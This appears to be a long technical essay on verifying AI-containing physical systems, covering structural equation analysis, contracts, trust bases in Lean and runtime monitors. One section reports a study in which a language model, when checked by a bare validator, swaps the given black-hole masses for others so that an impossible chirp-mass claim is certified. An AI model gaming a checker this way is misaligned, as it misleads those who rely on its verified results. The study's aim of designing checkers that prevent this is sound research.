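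MAVO lets a designer record that a diagram may lack parts, but no checker can analyse a connection that is missing from the diagram. Engineers have to look for such connections in other ways, for instance by reviewing which parts share a processor, power supply or data line, and by overloading the network in tests while measuring how quickly the radar triggers the brakes.

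## Structural analysis of equations and dependencies

Structural analysis needs only the connections in a design, not numerical values, so engineers can do it early, and it is fast enough for very large models. The term covers two different analyses.

Structural analysis of equations shows whether the equations of a physical model determine every unknown and whether any are left over to reveal a fault. Dependency analysis examines the claims in a design argument and shows which assumptions nothing in the design supports. Both use graphs, but the same pattern can mean different things in each. A loop among equations is ordinary and means that they have to be solved together, while a loop among claims may mean that the argument is circular.

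### Equations and unknowns

The graph of a physical model has one node for each equation and one for each unknown, and a line connects each equation to every unknown that appears in it. A *matching* is a set of lines in which no two share a node, so it pairs equations with unknowns. If a matching covers every node, each unknown is paired with a different equation that can be used to determine it, and no equations are left over.

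A system can have as many equations as unknowns and still not determine every unknown. For example, if a system has three equations and three unknowns, x, y and z, but the equations contain only x and y, then no equation constrains z, and there is one equation too many for x and y.

The Dulmage–Mendelsohn decomposition finds such problems. Benveniste, Caillaud and Malandain (2021), in *Structural Analysis of Multimode DAE Systems*, define it by starting from a matching that is as large as possible and following paths that alternate between lines in the matching and lines outside it. This splits any system into three parts:

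- the *over-determined* part is everything such paths reach from an unmatched equation, and it has more equations than unknowns;
- the *under-determined* part is everything they reach from an unmatched unknown, and it has too few equations;
- the *exactly determined* part is the rest.

The split is the same for every maximum matching. A model used for simulation should be exactly determined throughout. To detect faults, engineers need an over-determined part, because a surplus equation gives a second way to calculate a quantity, and a fault can then appear as a disagreement between the two values.

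### A tank with an AI controller

Suppose a learned controller operates the valve that lets water into a tank. Let h be the water level, S the area of the tank's base, q_in the inflow and q_out the outflow. The model has two physical equations and two sensors, with readings y₁ and y₂:

1. mass balance: S · dh/dt = q_in − q_out
2. outflow law: q_out = k√h
3. level sensor: y₁ = h
4. outflow sensor: y₂ = q_out

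The level and its rate of change count as one unknown here, because a continuous record of the level also gives the rate.

**Inflow known.** If a meter measures the inflow, only h and q_out are unknown. The two sensor equations can be matched to them, which leaves the mass balance and the outflow law as surplus. Paths from these two equations reach everything else, so the whole system is over-determined. Putting the readings into the mass balance gives a check:

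S · dy₁/dt − q_in + y₂ = 0.

A leak removes water that the mass balance doesn't include, so the left side becomes minus the leak rate. Suppose the base is 2 m² and water flows in at 10 litres per second and out at 8. The level should rise by 1 mm per second. If it stays still, 2 litres per second are missing.

Without the inflow meter, the three unknowns are h, q_out and q_in. Because q_in appears only in the mass balance, every largest matching pairs those two. The outflow law is still surplus, but paths from it reach only h, q_out and the two sensor equations. The mass balance and q_in therefore form the exactly determined part, so the mass balance can only be used to calculate the inflow, and no equation is left to check the result.

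In the numerical example, a steady level and an outflow of 8 litres per second give a calculated inflow of 8. This is correct if the controller has partly closed the valve, but wrong if the controller is still supplying 10 and the tank is leaking 2. The two sensors give the same readings in both cases, so they cannot distinguish a leak from the controller's action.

The meter also helps to locate other faults. When the inflow is known, any three of the four equations give a check, and a single fault affects every check except the one that does not use the broken equation. Without the inflow, the only remaining check uses the outflow law and both sensors. It can reveal a blocked outlet or a faulty sensor but cannot distinguish between them.

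A designer might record the controller's command to the valve instead of fitting a meter. This adds an equation that gives the inflow for each command, and the leak becomes detectable again. But every check that uses the mass balance then also uses the valve equation, so the checks cannot distinguish a leak from a valve that opens less than commanded. In either case, the analysis needs only the command or the resulting flow, not a model of the neural network.

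### What the graph cannot show

A complete matching does not prove that the equations have a unique solution. Benveniste and colleagues show that a complete matching makes the system's coefficient matrix invertible for almost all values of its non-zero entries. The exceptions have zero probability if the values are drawn at random from a continuous range, but coefficients set by physical laws are not random. For example, if water circulates in a closed loop with flows x and y between two junctions, the balance at one junction is x − y = 0 and at the other y − x = 0. These equations have a complete matching, but the second repeats the first, so they have no unique solution.

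By contrast, a square system with no complete matching has a singular matrix whatever values its nonzero entries take. Similarly, a leak in the tank is hidden when the inflow is unknown, because a change in inflow can always produce the same readings.

The finding that a leak is detectable is weaker, because it does not establish how large the leak must be to be detected. A leak of 0.01 litres per second changes the level by 0.005 mm per second, which sensor noise could easily hide. A fault can also cancel out of a check. If the level sensor always reads 5 cm too high, the rate of change is still correct, so the mass balance check does not detect the fault. The outflow law would reveal it, since it uses the level itself.

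Each graph also describes only one mode of operation. If the tank overflows, different equations apply. *Structural Methods for handling mode changes in multimode DAE systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of modes typically grows exponentially with the number of subsystems.

Switching modes can itself create a conflict. When a clutch joins two shafts that are turning at different speeds, the old mode has fixed the speeds, but the new mode requires them to be equal. At that instant there are five equations for four unknowns. The 2021 method uses the decomposition to find the conflict and delays the equal-speed requirement by one infinitely short time step.

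### The Σ-method

Physical models usually combine equations about rates of change with algebraic constraints. Such models are called *differential-algebraic equations* (DAEs), and engineers often write them in the Modelica language. A constraint can contain information about a rate that becomes usable only after the constraint is differentiated.

Suppose the designer of the tank wants to know what inflow would keep the level exactly on a moving target r. The equation h = r replaces the two sensor equations. It gives the level, and the outflow law then gives the outflow. Calculating the inflow from the mass balance also requires dh/dt. Differentiating the target equation gives dh/dt = dr/dt, so the required inflow is S · dr/dt + k√r.

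John Pryce's *Σ-method* works out which equations to differentiate and how often:

1. For each equation f and each unknown x in it, record σ(f, x), the order of the highest derivative of x that appears. It is 0 for x itself and 1 for its rate of change.
2. Among the complete matchings, find one with the largest total of these numbers.
3. Find the smallest non-negative whole numbers c(f) and d(x) such that d(x) − c(f) ≥ σ(f, x) for every line in the graph, with equality for the lines in the matching.

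Each equation f must then be differentiated c(f) times, and d(x) is the highest derivative of x in the result.

The tank's equations have only one complete matching, which pairs the target equation with h, the outflow law with q_out and the mass balance with q_in. Because dh/dt appears in the mass balance, d(h) must be at least 1. The matched line between the target equation and h has σ = 0, so c for the target equation must equal d(h). In the smallest solution both are 1, so the target equation is differentiated once and the others not at all, as in the calculation by hand.

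### Analysing each component once

Modelica models consist of components, but most tools expand them into one long list of equations before analysis. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues write in *Towards the separate compilation of Modelica* that this list can be exponentially larger than the original model. In 2023 they proposed extending the Σ-method to incomplete systems, so that each type of component needs only one analysis.

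A component on its own usually has more unknowns than equations, because the rest of the system determines some of them. One example is a small circuit with 11 equations and 12 unknowns. It shares two of the unknowns, its current and its voltage, with its surroundings. If the surroundings fix either one, the circuit determines the other.

The component's *structural interface* lists these options. For each one, it gives the matching total from step 2, which is 3 when the circuit determines the current and 2 when it determines the voltage. It also gives the constraints from step 3 on the shared unknowns. To combine two components, the algorithm selects options so that they don't both determine the same unknown and the sum of the totals is as large as possible. After combining everything, it works back down to the components and calculates how many times to differentiate each equation.

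Caillaud, Benveniste and Malandain, in *Benchmarking the Modular Structural Analysis Algorithm* (2025), compared this approach with a conventional analysis of the whole list.

| Model | Result for the component-based analysis |
|---|---|
| Vibrating string, up to about 10⁹ equations | Time grows with the logarithm of the number of equations; faster except below a few hundred equations |
| Urban heating network, up to about 10⁶ equations | Faster above about 7,000 equations |
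| Heat flow in one dimension, divided evenly by hand | Time grows with the logarithm of the number of equations; faster for large models |
| The same heat flow, divided unevenly by software | About as slow as the conventional analysis for large models |

The result for the string is impressive but depends on the string's regularity. The model repeatedly divides the string into halves made of identical elements, so the algorithm has few different interfaces to compute. The heating network is closer to an industrial system. Caillaud and colleagues describe its scaling as near-logarithmic in their abstract, but say in the results that it is not logarithmic. They acknowledge that the approach does not handle densely connected models, such as square grids of components, well.

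### Contracts without inputs and outputs

The circuit that can determine either its current or its voltage also illustrates a problem with assume-guarantee contracts. A designer has to know which quantities the environment controls to write an assumption, but many physical components, unlike software, have no fixed inputs and outputs.

In *Constraint-Behavior Contracts*, Yu, Incer and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli illustrate the problem using a 2-ohm resistor that can withstand 8 watts. The resistor obeys V = 2I and dissipates 8 watts at 2 amperes, so a designer could write the assumption |I| ≤ 2 and the guarantee V = 2I. This works when the rest of the circuit sets the current.

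Suppose the rest of the circuit instead sets the voltage to 2 volts. The resistor can then carry only 1 ampere, but the contract also permits 10 amperes, because that current breaks the assumption and the guarantee no longer applies.

A *constraint-behaviour contract* replaces the assumption and guarantee with two other sets. The behaviour B is the physical law, here V = 2I, and the constraint C is the limit within which the law applies, here VI ≤ 8. The law is first applied to the value the environment sets, and the result is then compared with the limit. At 2 volts, the law gives 1 ampere and 2 watts, which is within the limit. At 6 volts, it gives 3 amperes and 18 watts, which exceeds the limit, so the resistor may fail and the contract does not specify its behaviour. The same contract works if the environment sets the current instead of the voltage.

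Two of these contracts combine by intersection, which gives (C₁ ∩ C₂, B₁ ∩ B₂). Suppose the 2-ohm resistor, which can withstand 8 watts, is connected in parallel with a 4-ohm resistor that can withstand 16. The 2-ohm resistor takes two thirds of the power, so it reaches its limit when the total is 12 watts, although the two ratings add up to 24. Yu and colleagues show that the combined contract meets a specification for 12 watts but would not meet one for more.

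Every constraint-behaviour contract is equivalent to an assume-guarantee contract with the assumption C ∪ ¬B and the guarantee B, so the new form does not increase what contracts can express. For the resistor, the assumption becomes "the power is at most 8 watts, or V is not equal to 2I", which is correct but hard to write and harder to review. Because the two forms are equivalent, designers can use both in one system. In a drone example, Yu and colleagues give the battery, motors and propellers constraint-behaviour contracts, but state the requirement that thrust be at least equal to weight as an assume-guarantee contract.

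Fixed inputs and outputs prevent a component from satisfying its contract by contradicting its environment. If the two contradicted each other, they would have no trace in common, and any guarantee would hold trivially. *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems* (Westman and Nyberg, 2017) prevents this in another way. It requires the environment to stay within the assumption A and share at least one trace with the guarantee G, and it requires the component to allow every trace in A ∩ G. The component and environment therefore have at least one trace in common.

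### The graph of assumptions and guarantees

The second kind of structural analysis examines how the claims in a design depend on each other. Its graph has a node for each assumption and guarantee. Arrows run from each guarantee to the assumptions in its contract, and from each assumption to the guarantee that *discharges* it, meaning the guarantee that ensures it holds. Following the arrows from the safety claim therefore leads to every assumption and guarantee it depends on.

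In the braking example, the claim that the vehicle stops in time depends on the guarantees of the controller and the brakes. The contracts for the controller, the brakes and the network contain the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Which part needs it | What discharges it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates are within 2 m | Controller | The network's guarantee |
| Visibility is good | Network | Nothing |
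| The obstacle is stationary | Controller | Nothing |
| The obstacle is in view from more than 19 m | Controller | Nothing |
| Speed is at most 10 m/s | Controller, brakes | Nothing |
| The road is dry | Brakes | Nothing |

Five assumptions have no outgoing arrow, which shows that they are undischarged. The same five remained after the earlier derivation, but here the designer can find them without algebra.

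This graph has no cycles. The earlier variant with motion blur and a speed controller would add one. A cycle is not necessarily a mistake, but it means the argument needs the circular rule.

Two of the three contracts, the controller's and the brakes', depend on the speed assumption, so both guarantees can fail together if it is false. At 12 m/s, the vehicle can be just over 9 m from the obstacle when the brakes take hold, but it needs 14.4 m to stop. It could then hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

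Adding the independent radar from the partial model gives the safety claim a second line of support, so the claim no longer depends on good visibility or the network's error bound. It still depends on the speed, the dry road, the stationary obstacle and the brakes, because both lines of support rely on them. As in the partial model, a computer shared by the network and the radar appears in the graph only if someone has included it.

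An arrow shows only that a guarantee is meant to discharge an assumption. If the network's bound were 2.5 m, the arrow would look the same, but the vehicle could be 9.5 m from the obstacle when it needs 10 m to stop. Engineers therefore have to check each arrow against the actual figures. They also have to record which guarantees have been proved, since the arrows do not show this.

### Tracing a failure back to its cause

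The same kind of graph helps after something has gone wrong. Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, extended Pacti so that it records which statements in the components' contracts it used to derive each system guarantee. When a log shows that the system broke a guarantee although its own assumptions held, the method works backwards:

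1. Find the component statements from which Pacti derived the broken guarantee, and check them against the log.
2. If a component broke its guarantee, check its assumptions.
3. If the assumptions held, the component is faulty or its contract is wrong.
4. If an assumption failed, find the guarantees of other components that should have ensured it, and repeat.

In a small example, one component guarantees a ≤ 2 and another guarantees b ≤ 3. A third assumes that a and b are at most 5, and guarantees that its output o exceeds neither. The system should therefore keep o ≤ 2, but the logged values are a = 2, b = 7 and o = 3. The method finds that the third component broke its guarantee o ≤ a, but also that its assumption b ≤ 5 had failed. It traces the failed assumption to the second component, whose own assumptions held, and identifies that component as faulty. The method checked six of the ten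 statements, by Graebener and colleagues' count.

The third component may also be faulty, since the high value of b does not obviously explain why o exceeded a. The method cannot determine whether it is, because that component's assumption had failed.

The larger example is Alice, a self-driving vehicle that the California Institute of Technology entered in a 2007 competition. As Alice braked near a junction where other cars were waiting, its lidar sensors tilted towards the ground and it briefly lost sight of the cars. After stopping, it detected them again but treated them as new arrivals and drove into the junction ahead of them. Graebener and colleagues modelled a simplified version with contracts for perception, planning and movement over two time steps. Their method had to check 50 of 656 component statements (7.6%) to trace the failure to the perception component.

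That percentage makes the search look narrower than it was, because the example includes 100 unrelated guarantees added to each of the three components, or 600 over the two time steps. Only 56 statements concerned the junction, so the method may have checked nearly all of the relevant ones. Although the method has to check everything in the worst case, the example shows that it can ignore unrelated parts of a large specification, but not that it can narrow the search much within the relevant part.

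The method also cannot find a fault that has not yet affected a system guarantee, or two faults that cancel each other out. It needs a log of the right quantities. If the braking vehicle hit an obstacle, investigators would have to compare the network's estimates with the true distances. The vehicle did not know those distances, so investigators would have to reconstruct them from another sensor or from measurements at the scene. They would also need to know whether visibility was good, since the network's contract does not cover fog.

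## Marking which parts are verified and which are trusted

Trust marking gives every claim in the dependency graph a label for what supports it:

- *proved*: a mathematical derivation shows that it is true;
- *exhaustively checked*: a tool has examined every case in a model;
- *tested*: it held in a sample of runs;
- *measured*: the figure comes from instruments;
- *judged*: a named person decided it and recorded the reasons;
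- *assumed*: it concerns the outside world, and nothing in the design ensures it.

Claims that have been proved or exhaustively checked are marked as verified, and the rest are marked as trusted. The labels describe the kind of support a claim has, not the amount, so a trusted claim based on careful measurement can deserve more confidence than a verified claim based on a proof about a poor model.

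A conclusion inherits every unproved label beneath it. Let T(c) be the trust base of a claim c. If nobody has verified c and it does not follow from other claims, T(c) contains c itself. If c follows from the claims c₁ to cₙ by a derivation r, then

T(c) = T(c₁) ∪ … ∪ T(cₙ) ∪ T(r).

A conclusion that follows from nine proved claims and one guess therefore has the guess in its trust base. The term T(r) is needed because the derivation can also be wrong. If an engineer did the derivation by hand, the conclusion relies on the engineer's work. If a program checked it, the conclusion relies on the program.

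### The braking example with labels

Suppose the team that designs the braking vehicle has collected the following support.

| Claim | Support | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates are within 2 m in good visibility | 3,000 approaches to different obstacles, none with a larger error | Tested |
| The controller commands full braking at the first estimate of 17 m or less and keeps the brakes on | A model checker examined every state in a model of the controller | Exhaustively checked |
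| The frame interval plus the delay until the brakes take hold is at most 0.5 s | Timing on the vehicle | Measured |
| On a dry road, the brakes slow the vehicle by at least 5 m/s² | Instrumented runs on a track | Measured |
| Visibility is good; the obstacle is stationary; it is in view from more than 19 m; speed is at most 10 m/s; the road is dry | Nothing in the design | Assumed (five claims) |
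| If all of the above is true, the vehicle stops in time | A proof assistant checked the derivation | Proved |
| Stopping for stationary obstacles is enough on this vehicle's route | The lead safety engineer signed a review | Judged |

The trust base of "the vehicle stops in time" contains eight of these claims: the network's error bound, the two measurements and the five assumptions. It also contains the model checker, the proof assistant and the match between the controller's model and its real code. The further claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe on its route adds the engineer's judgement to the trust base. Only two rows of the table are verified, so the team would hide everything else if it called the braking "verified".

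The contract for the controller and actuator now has two rows, because checking the software does not show how long the hydraulics take to respond. Each label should also include any figures that qualify it. The network's label should give a failure rate of at most about one in 1,000 approaches, with 95% confidence, and the same figures apply to the conclusion. Each label should also name the version it covers, because the first row is no longer valid once the developers retrain the network.

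When a claim has more than one line of support, as it does once the design includes the independent radar, it is better to apply the inheritance rule to each line separately. Combining the camera's and the radar's trust bases into one set would wrongly imply that the claim needs the network.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A team can label only the claims it has listed. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, the survey that found few explicit assumptions about perception, suggests which claims tend to be missing. It collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance published between 2014 and 2024, and tagged each assumption by subject, often with several tags.

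Of all the tags, 53.8% concerned the model, such as its mathematical form or how well it matches the real machine. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception combined. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27%, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety than for feasibility or performance. Authors usually treated a neural network as a generic function. Many safety guarantees held only from certain starting states.

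These omissions matter because a proof is about a model. According to the survey, the guarantee holds for the real system if it holds for the model and the assumptions hold for the model and the real system together. A reader without the full list of assumptions cannot tell when that inference is justified. A well-stated assumption can be simple. For example, the survey cites a paper on control with missing measurements that requires at most k of any m consecutive readings to be missing, which an engineer can test on recorded data.

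The percentages describe what researchers write, which may differ from what engineers do. The survey relied on tagging papers by hand, and it warns that its broad tag for modelling abstractions may include some assumptions about sensing or networks. Its search probably over-represented work on modelling and verification, and some omissions may be due to page limits.

### How proof assistants keep the record

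Proof assistants already do much of this bookkeeping automatically. Lean, which ScenicProver uses, has a small core program called the kernel that only checks finished proofs, according to the Lean Language Reference. A person, an AI model or other software can search for the proof, and mistakes in the search do no harm because the kernel rejects invalid proofs.

Lean's editor shows a double tick beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. Lean also lets an author fill a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and treats the gap as an *axiom*, a statement accepted without proof. The tick can mislead because a theorem still gets one if it uses an earlier theorem with such a gap, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains.

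A separate Lean command therefore applies the inheritance rule automatically, by listing every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. Three standard axioms are harmless. An entry for "sorry" means that some step the theorem depends on is unfinished, and any other entry means that the theorem can be trusted only as far as that axiom. Lean can obtain some results by running compiled code, which the kernel does not check. A single axiom used to stand for all of these results, but since version 4.29 each such computation adds its own, which makes the list more precise.

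Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, extends the practice to a system that includes AI. A machine-learning component scores how well a product matches each element of a patent claim, and Lean checks calculations on those scores. The pipeline accepts a certificate only if the kernel accepts it and the listing shows no axioms beyond the three standard ones. A table near the start of the paper gives the status of every result. It shows that, despite the paper's title, most of the theorems about the algorithms are still informal sketches. Koomullil compares the guarantee to that of a verified calculator, which gets the arithmetic right whatever figures the user enters.

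Even Lean's strictest procedure for checking a proof leaves some things to trust. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, software builds the proof in isolation, and a second, independently written checker examines it. The reference manual recommends this procedure for high-risk cases, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the software that compares the statements, the isolation, and the statement itself, and to trust that no bug affects every checker.

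Events in July 2026 showed that a small checker can be wrong. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could make it accept any statement, although the bug did not affect the strict procedure. Three days after the fix, someone published an exploit presented as a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that both the kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it, and that it left no trace in the list of axioms.

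One response is to prove properties of the checker. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another independent checker, written in Lean itself, and proves parts of the kernel correct. The checker runs 20% to 50% slower than the original, which is fast enough to check Lean's main mathematical library. The program that produces the labels also needs to be checked. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) asked for a tool that tracks the axioms behind each statement without using Lean's own listing command, which may contain bugs.

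### A sound checker and a wrong specification

The word "verified" can blur two questions. One is whether the checker is *sound*, meaning that it accepts only things that satisfy the formal specification. The other is *formalisation fidelity*, whether the specification captures what people meant. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, distinguishes them by treating the requirement R, the formal specification S and the checker V as separate objects. Soundness concerns the step from V to S, and engineers can sometimes prove it. Fidelity concerns the step from S to R. When R is a sentence in ordinary language, engineers cannot formally compare S with it, so they have to rely on review, test cases and independent attempts to write the same specification. Someone also has to approve S, but Tan stresses that this approval does not prove S is faithful to R.

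In the braking example, S covers only stationary obstacles. If a child runs into the road, the vehicle can hit the child without violating S, and a better proof assistant would not help.

A verified program can have both a gap in its specification and a bug in the code it trusts. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib on generated inputs. The application code produced no memory faults in 105 million runs (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026), but the testing found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, because the specification did not address that behaviour. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code used by every compiled Lean program. A published trust base would have included the runtime, but not the missing specification, because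 nobody had thought of it.

Tan also works out how much fidelity matters when AI takes over a task that people do now. Suppose a sound checker admits a share P of the AI's outputs and sends the rest to a process as good as the existing one. Let q be the error rate that the existing process would have had on the admitted cases, and γ the share of admitted outputs that satisfy S but not R. The probability of a correct result then changes by

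P × (q − γ).

If P is 80%, q is 3% and γ is 1%, the new process is correct 1.6 percentage points more often. If γ is 5%, it is correct 1.6 points less often, even though the checker never makes a mistake. The formula applies only to recurring tasks, and γ is hard to estimate because it includes only cases where the specification has missed something.

As AI systems produce more of the proofs, people will have to put more effort into specifications. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, Ammann expects that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is funding research into tools that would help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, but the plan does not claim that such tools already work at scale.

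### The wing-spar study

In Tan's framework, an engineer records the conditions that the result of each step in an engineering project depends on. The engineer then labels the support for each condition as mathematical proof, empirical data, engineering evidence (such as review or testing) or a decision by someone with authority. Only proofs "discharge" a condition, while the other kinds of support satisfy it "with stated evidence".

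Tan tried this on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the beam that carries a wing's load. AI helped design and analyse the part but did not control anything. The project had 17 steps. In one, a program could accept an AI model's result without a person. Six steps used established software, four used AI drafts that a person had to accept, and in the other six a person made the decision with AI advice.

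Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that generates the spar's geometry. An automatic gate measured the geometry, which passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. The gate had not been proved sound, but it had given the expected answer in 32 test cases, some with deliberate errors, so Tan tagged its soundness as engineering evidence. The accepted geometry inherits that tag.

The stress results were less clear. The software divides the spar into small elements and calculates the stress in each, and a trustworthy answer should hardly change when the elements get smaller. Tan had set a rule in advance that the stress must meet its limit and change by no more than 5% between the medium and fine divisions. In the flange, the strip along the edge of the spar, the stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9% relative to the finer result. Although the higher figure is only 53% of the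 469 megapascals at which the metal yields, none of the four stress criteria passed under the rule, and they went to human judgement. The two buckling criteria passed because their results were both favourable and stable.

Poor fidelity was part of the cause. Tan had expected an artificial peak where the spar is clamped, and the rule excluded that area. The highest remaining stress was at the other end, where the model applies the load, which the rule did not exclude. A later check found that the stress in the middle of the flange changed by only about 0.2%, which suggests the flange's problem lies at its ends. But the result for a stiffener also failed to settle, and Tan did not use the later check to change any verdict.

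The study shows that labels and rules fixed in advance can stop a favourable number from counting as evidence. However, it covers a single run, and Tan wrote the rules, carried out the reviews and made the final judgements. The framework also has no rule for combining the records of different steps, so it lacks the trust base for the whole spar that the inheritance rule would add.

### Who supplies the value being checked

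A sound checker with the right specification can still certify the wrong thing if the part under test supplies its inputs. Vyas and Stoev (2026) tested this in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, using a language model to propose designs and ordinary code to check them against physical equations.

One task gives two black holes with masses of 36 and 29 suns and asks the model to verify that their *chirp mass* is 50. The chirp mass is a combination of the two masses that astronomers obtain from gravitational waves:

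(m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5).

The given masses have a chirp mass of 28.1, not the claimed 50, so the model should refuse. With a *bare validator*, the model submits the masses along with the claimed answer. It can replace the given masses with, say, two of 57.4 suns, which have a chirp mass of 50. The validator then correctly confirms a calculation about a different pair of black holes.

The alternative, which Vyas and Stoev call a structural contract, treats the given masses as inputs that the model cannot change and calculates the chirp mass from them. "Contract" here means a rule about who may set which values, not an assumption paired with a guarantee. Vyas and Stoev counted how often each version certified an impossible goal.

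| Conditions | Bare validator | Fixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Three astrophysics goals, no randomness in the model's output | 10 of 15 | Not reported |
| Same goals, high randomness | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Same goals, no randomness, a fault planted in the checking software | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 25 goals in five fields, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| 25 goals in five fields, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

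The 10 of 15 is the most striking figure and also the weakest. There is no exactly matching result for the fixed inputs. The 15 trials are three goals run five times each, and since the model tends to repeat itself with no randomness, they may amount to little more than three independent trials. The comparison at high randomness, 6 against 0, is fairer.

The zeros are convincing because the model has no way to enter other masses, which makes this kind of deception impossible by design. The trials only check that the software implements the design correctly. The trust base still contains the equations, the code and whatever transfers the masses from the task into the fixed inputs. Vyas and Stoev wrote the goals themselves, and their employer funded the work.

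The same mistake is possible in the braking example. If testers check the 2 m bound by using a second output of the same network as the true distance, both outputs can be wrong together, and the test will pass.

### False comfort and paperwork

Critics can object that labels make matters worse, because a reader may see "proved" beside one claim and assume it applies to the whole system, or a team may fill in hundreds of labels that nobody reads.

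False comfort is a real danger, as Lean's tick and the title of Koomullil's paper show. The best protection is to publish the trust base next to the claim. The Ethereum Foundation does this for SP1, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. It explains that Lean proofs cover a number of SP1's constraints, then lists what a reader must still trust, including the tools that translated the code and the processor's specification into Lean, the theorem statements and the axioms. A short list like this gives critics specific assumptions to challenge, which the word "verified" alone does not.

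Software can work out which labels a conclusion inherits and flag labels that refer to an old version of a part, but it cannot tell whether a reviewer thought carefully before signing. Tan cites research in which people, including experts, relied too readily on automated advice, and training alone did not prevent it. A "judged" label may therefore record little more than a signature. A team can make it more informative only by recording what the reviewer examined and why they accepted it.

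Labels are worth the effort when they can change a decision, as the convergence rule did for the wing spar. Nobody has shown how often that happens. Tan had no comparable project without the records, so the study cannot show whether the records improved decisions or how much work they added.

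## What happens when an assumption fails in operation

The braking vehicle's trust base contains five assumptions about the street, and sooner or later one of them will be false while the vehicle is moving. In fog, the network's contract permits any estimate, so the proof that the vehicle stops in time no longer applies. Designers therefore have to decide in advance how the vehicle will detect that an assumption has failed and what it should do then.

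### Normal and abnormal contracts

In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) distinguishes verification, which shows that a system works correctly, from certification, which must also show that it cannot go badly wrong when some of its parts fail. He therefore adds one or more *abnormal* contracts to each component's normal one, stating what the component still guarantees after a failure in itself or in a component it relies on.

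His example is an aircraft's thrust reverser, which redirects engine thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. It normally uses data from the engine controller, but it also checks that the data are recent and intact and does something safe if they are not. In the extreme case, an abnormal contract assumes nothing about the other component, so it has to cover outputs that look malicious.

The braking example could have three levels of guarantee, with level 0 as the normal one.

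| Level | Network | Controller and actuator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An estimate within 2 m for every frame that shows the obstacle | The vehicle does not come within 10 m of the obstacle before the brakes take hold |
| 1 | An estimate within 2 m, or no estimate | The same, but any missing estimate stops the vehicle |
| 2 | Nothing | Nothing, unless the design includes the independent radar |

At level 1, the controller commands full braking when an estimate fails to arrive on time. The brakes take hold no later than they would have after an estimate of 17 m or less, so the original derivation still holds. If the controller instead tolerated one missing estimate at ten frames per second, the vehicle could travel another 1 m, so the braking threshold would have to rise to 18 m.

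Level 2 matters most for a learned component, because a network typically fails by producing a wrong number that looks ordinary. Rushby expects engineers to specify the kinds, numbers and arrival rates of the internal failures that a component must tolerate. Nobody can reliably specify this for a large network, so a cautious designer must allow for any output.

### Partitioning and the three properties

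Contracts cover only what passes through the interfaces between components. Rushby uses Concorde's tyres to show why this is a problem. Their normal interfaces with the aircraft concern weight, friction and heat, but a disintegrating tyre can also puncture the fuel tanks in the wing. He concludes that certifying components separately is infeasible in general, and limits his proposal to software, where engineers can enforce the interfaces.

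This enforcement, called *partitioning*, ensures that a failed component can affect others only by supplying wrong data or doing its own job badly. It cannot overwrite another component's memory, use up that component's processor time or block its messages. The protection has to come from outside the component, since a failed component may exceed its limits. Older aircraft had a separate computer for each function, but when functions share computers, the hardware and software that connect them must provide the partitioning. In the braking vehicle, a guaranteed share of processor time for the radar would prevent a busy network from delaying its readings.

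With partitioning in place, engineers verify three properties of the software:

- **Safe function.** The component performs its function safely under every combination of failures that it has to tolerate.
- **True guarantees.** Under the same combinations, it meets at least one of its normal or abnormal guarantees.
- **Controlled failure.** A failure in one component does not cause a worse one in another. If a component's internal faults are at severity level i, and every component it interacts with delivers a guarantee at level i or better, then it also delivers level i or better.

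Controlled failure prevents what Rushby calls a domino effect. Suppose a missing estimate makes the vehicle brake hard, and braking tilts the camera towards the road, much as it tilted the lidar on the self-driving vehicle Alice. The network's estimates could then be wrong by any amount, which moves the network from level 1 to level 2. The network therefore lacks controlled failure, but the vehicle still stops in time because the controller keeps braking regardless of later estimates.

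Rushby also recommends that no component let another control its progress. If the controller waited for a crashed network to acknowledge a message, it might never brake. It is also useful for a component to set a stored value to zero after reading it, so that it can tell whether a new value has arrived. If the network crashed and left "80 m" in memory, the controller would read 80 once and then zero, which would trigger braking.

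### Turning an assumption into a monitor

To use an abnormal contract, the vehicle often has to detect that the normal one no longer applies. An assumption states a condition on the trace, so engineers can turn it into a monitor that checks the condition as the system runs. But Zheng and colleagues warn that not every verified property can be monitored. The braking assumptions vary widely in how easily they can be monitored.

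| Assumption | What the vehicle can measure | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is at most 10 m/s | Wheel rotation | A small sensor error |
| Visibility is good | Contrast in the image, or how far fog scatters a light beam | Whether this matches the conditions in which the network was tested |
| The road is dry | Rain and surface moisture | Grip, until the vehicle brakes |
| The obstacle is stationary | Its relative speed, by radar | Whether it will start to move |
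| The obstacle is in view from more than 19 m | Nothing directly | Whether something is hiding an obstacle |
| Estimates are within 2 m | Nothing directly | The true distance |

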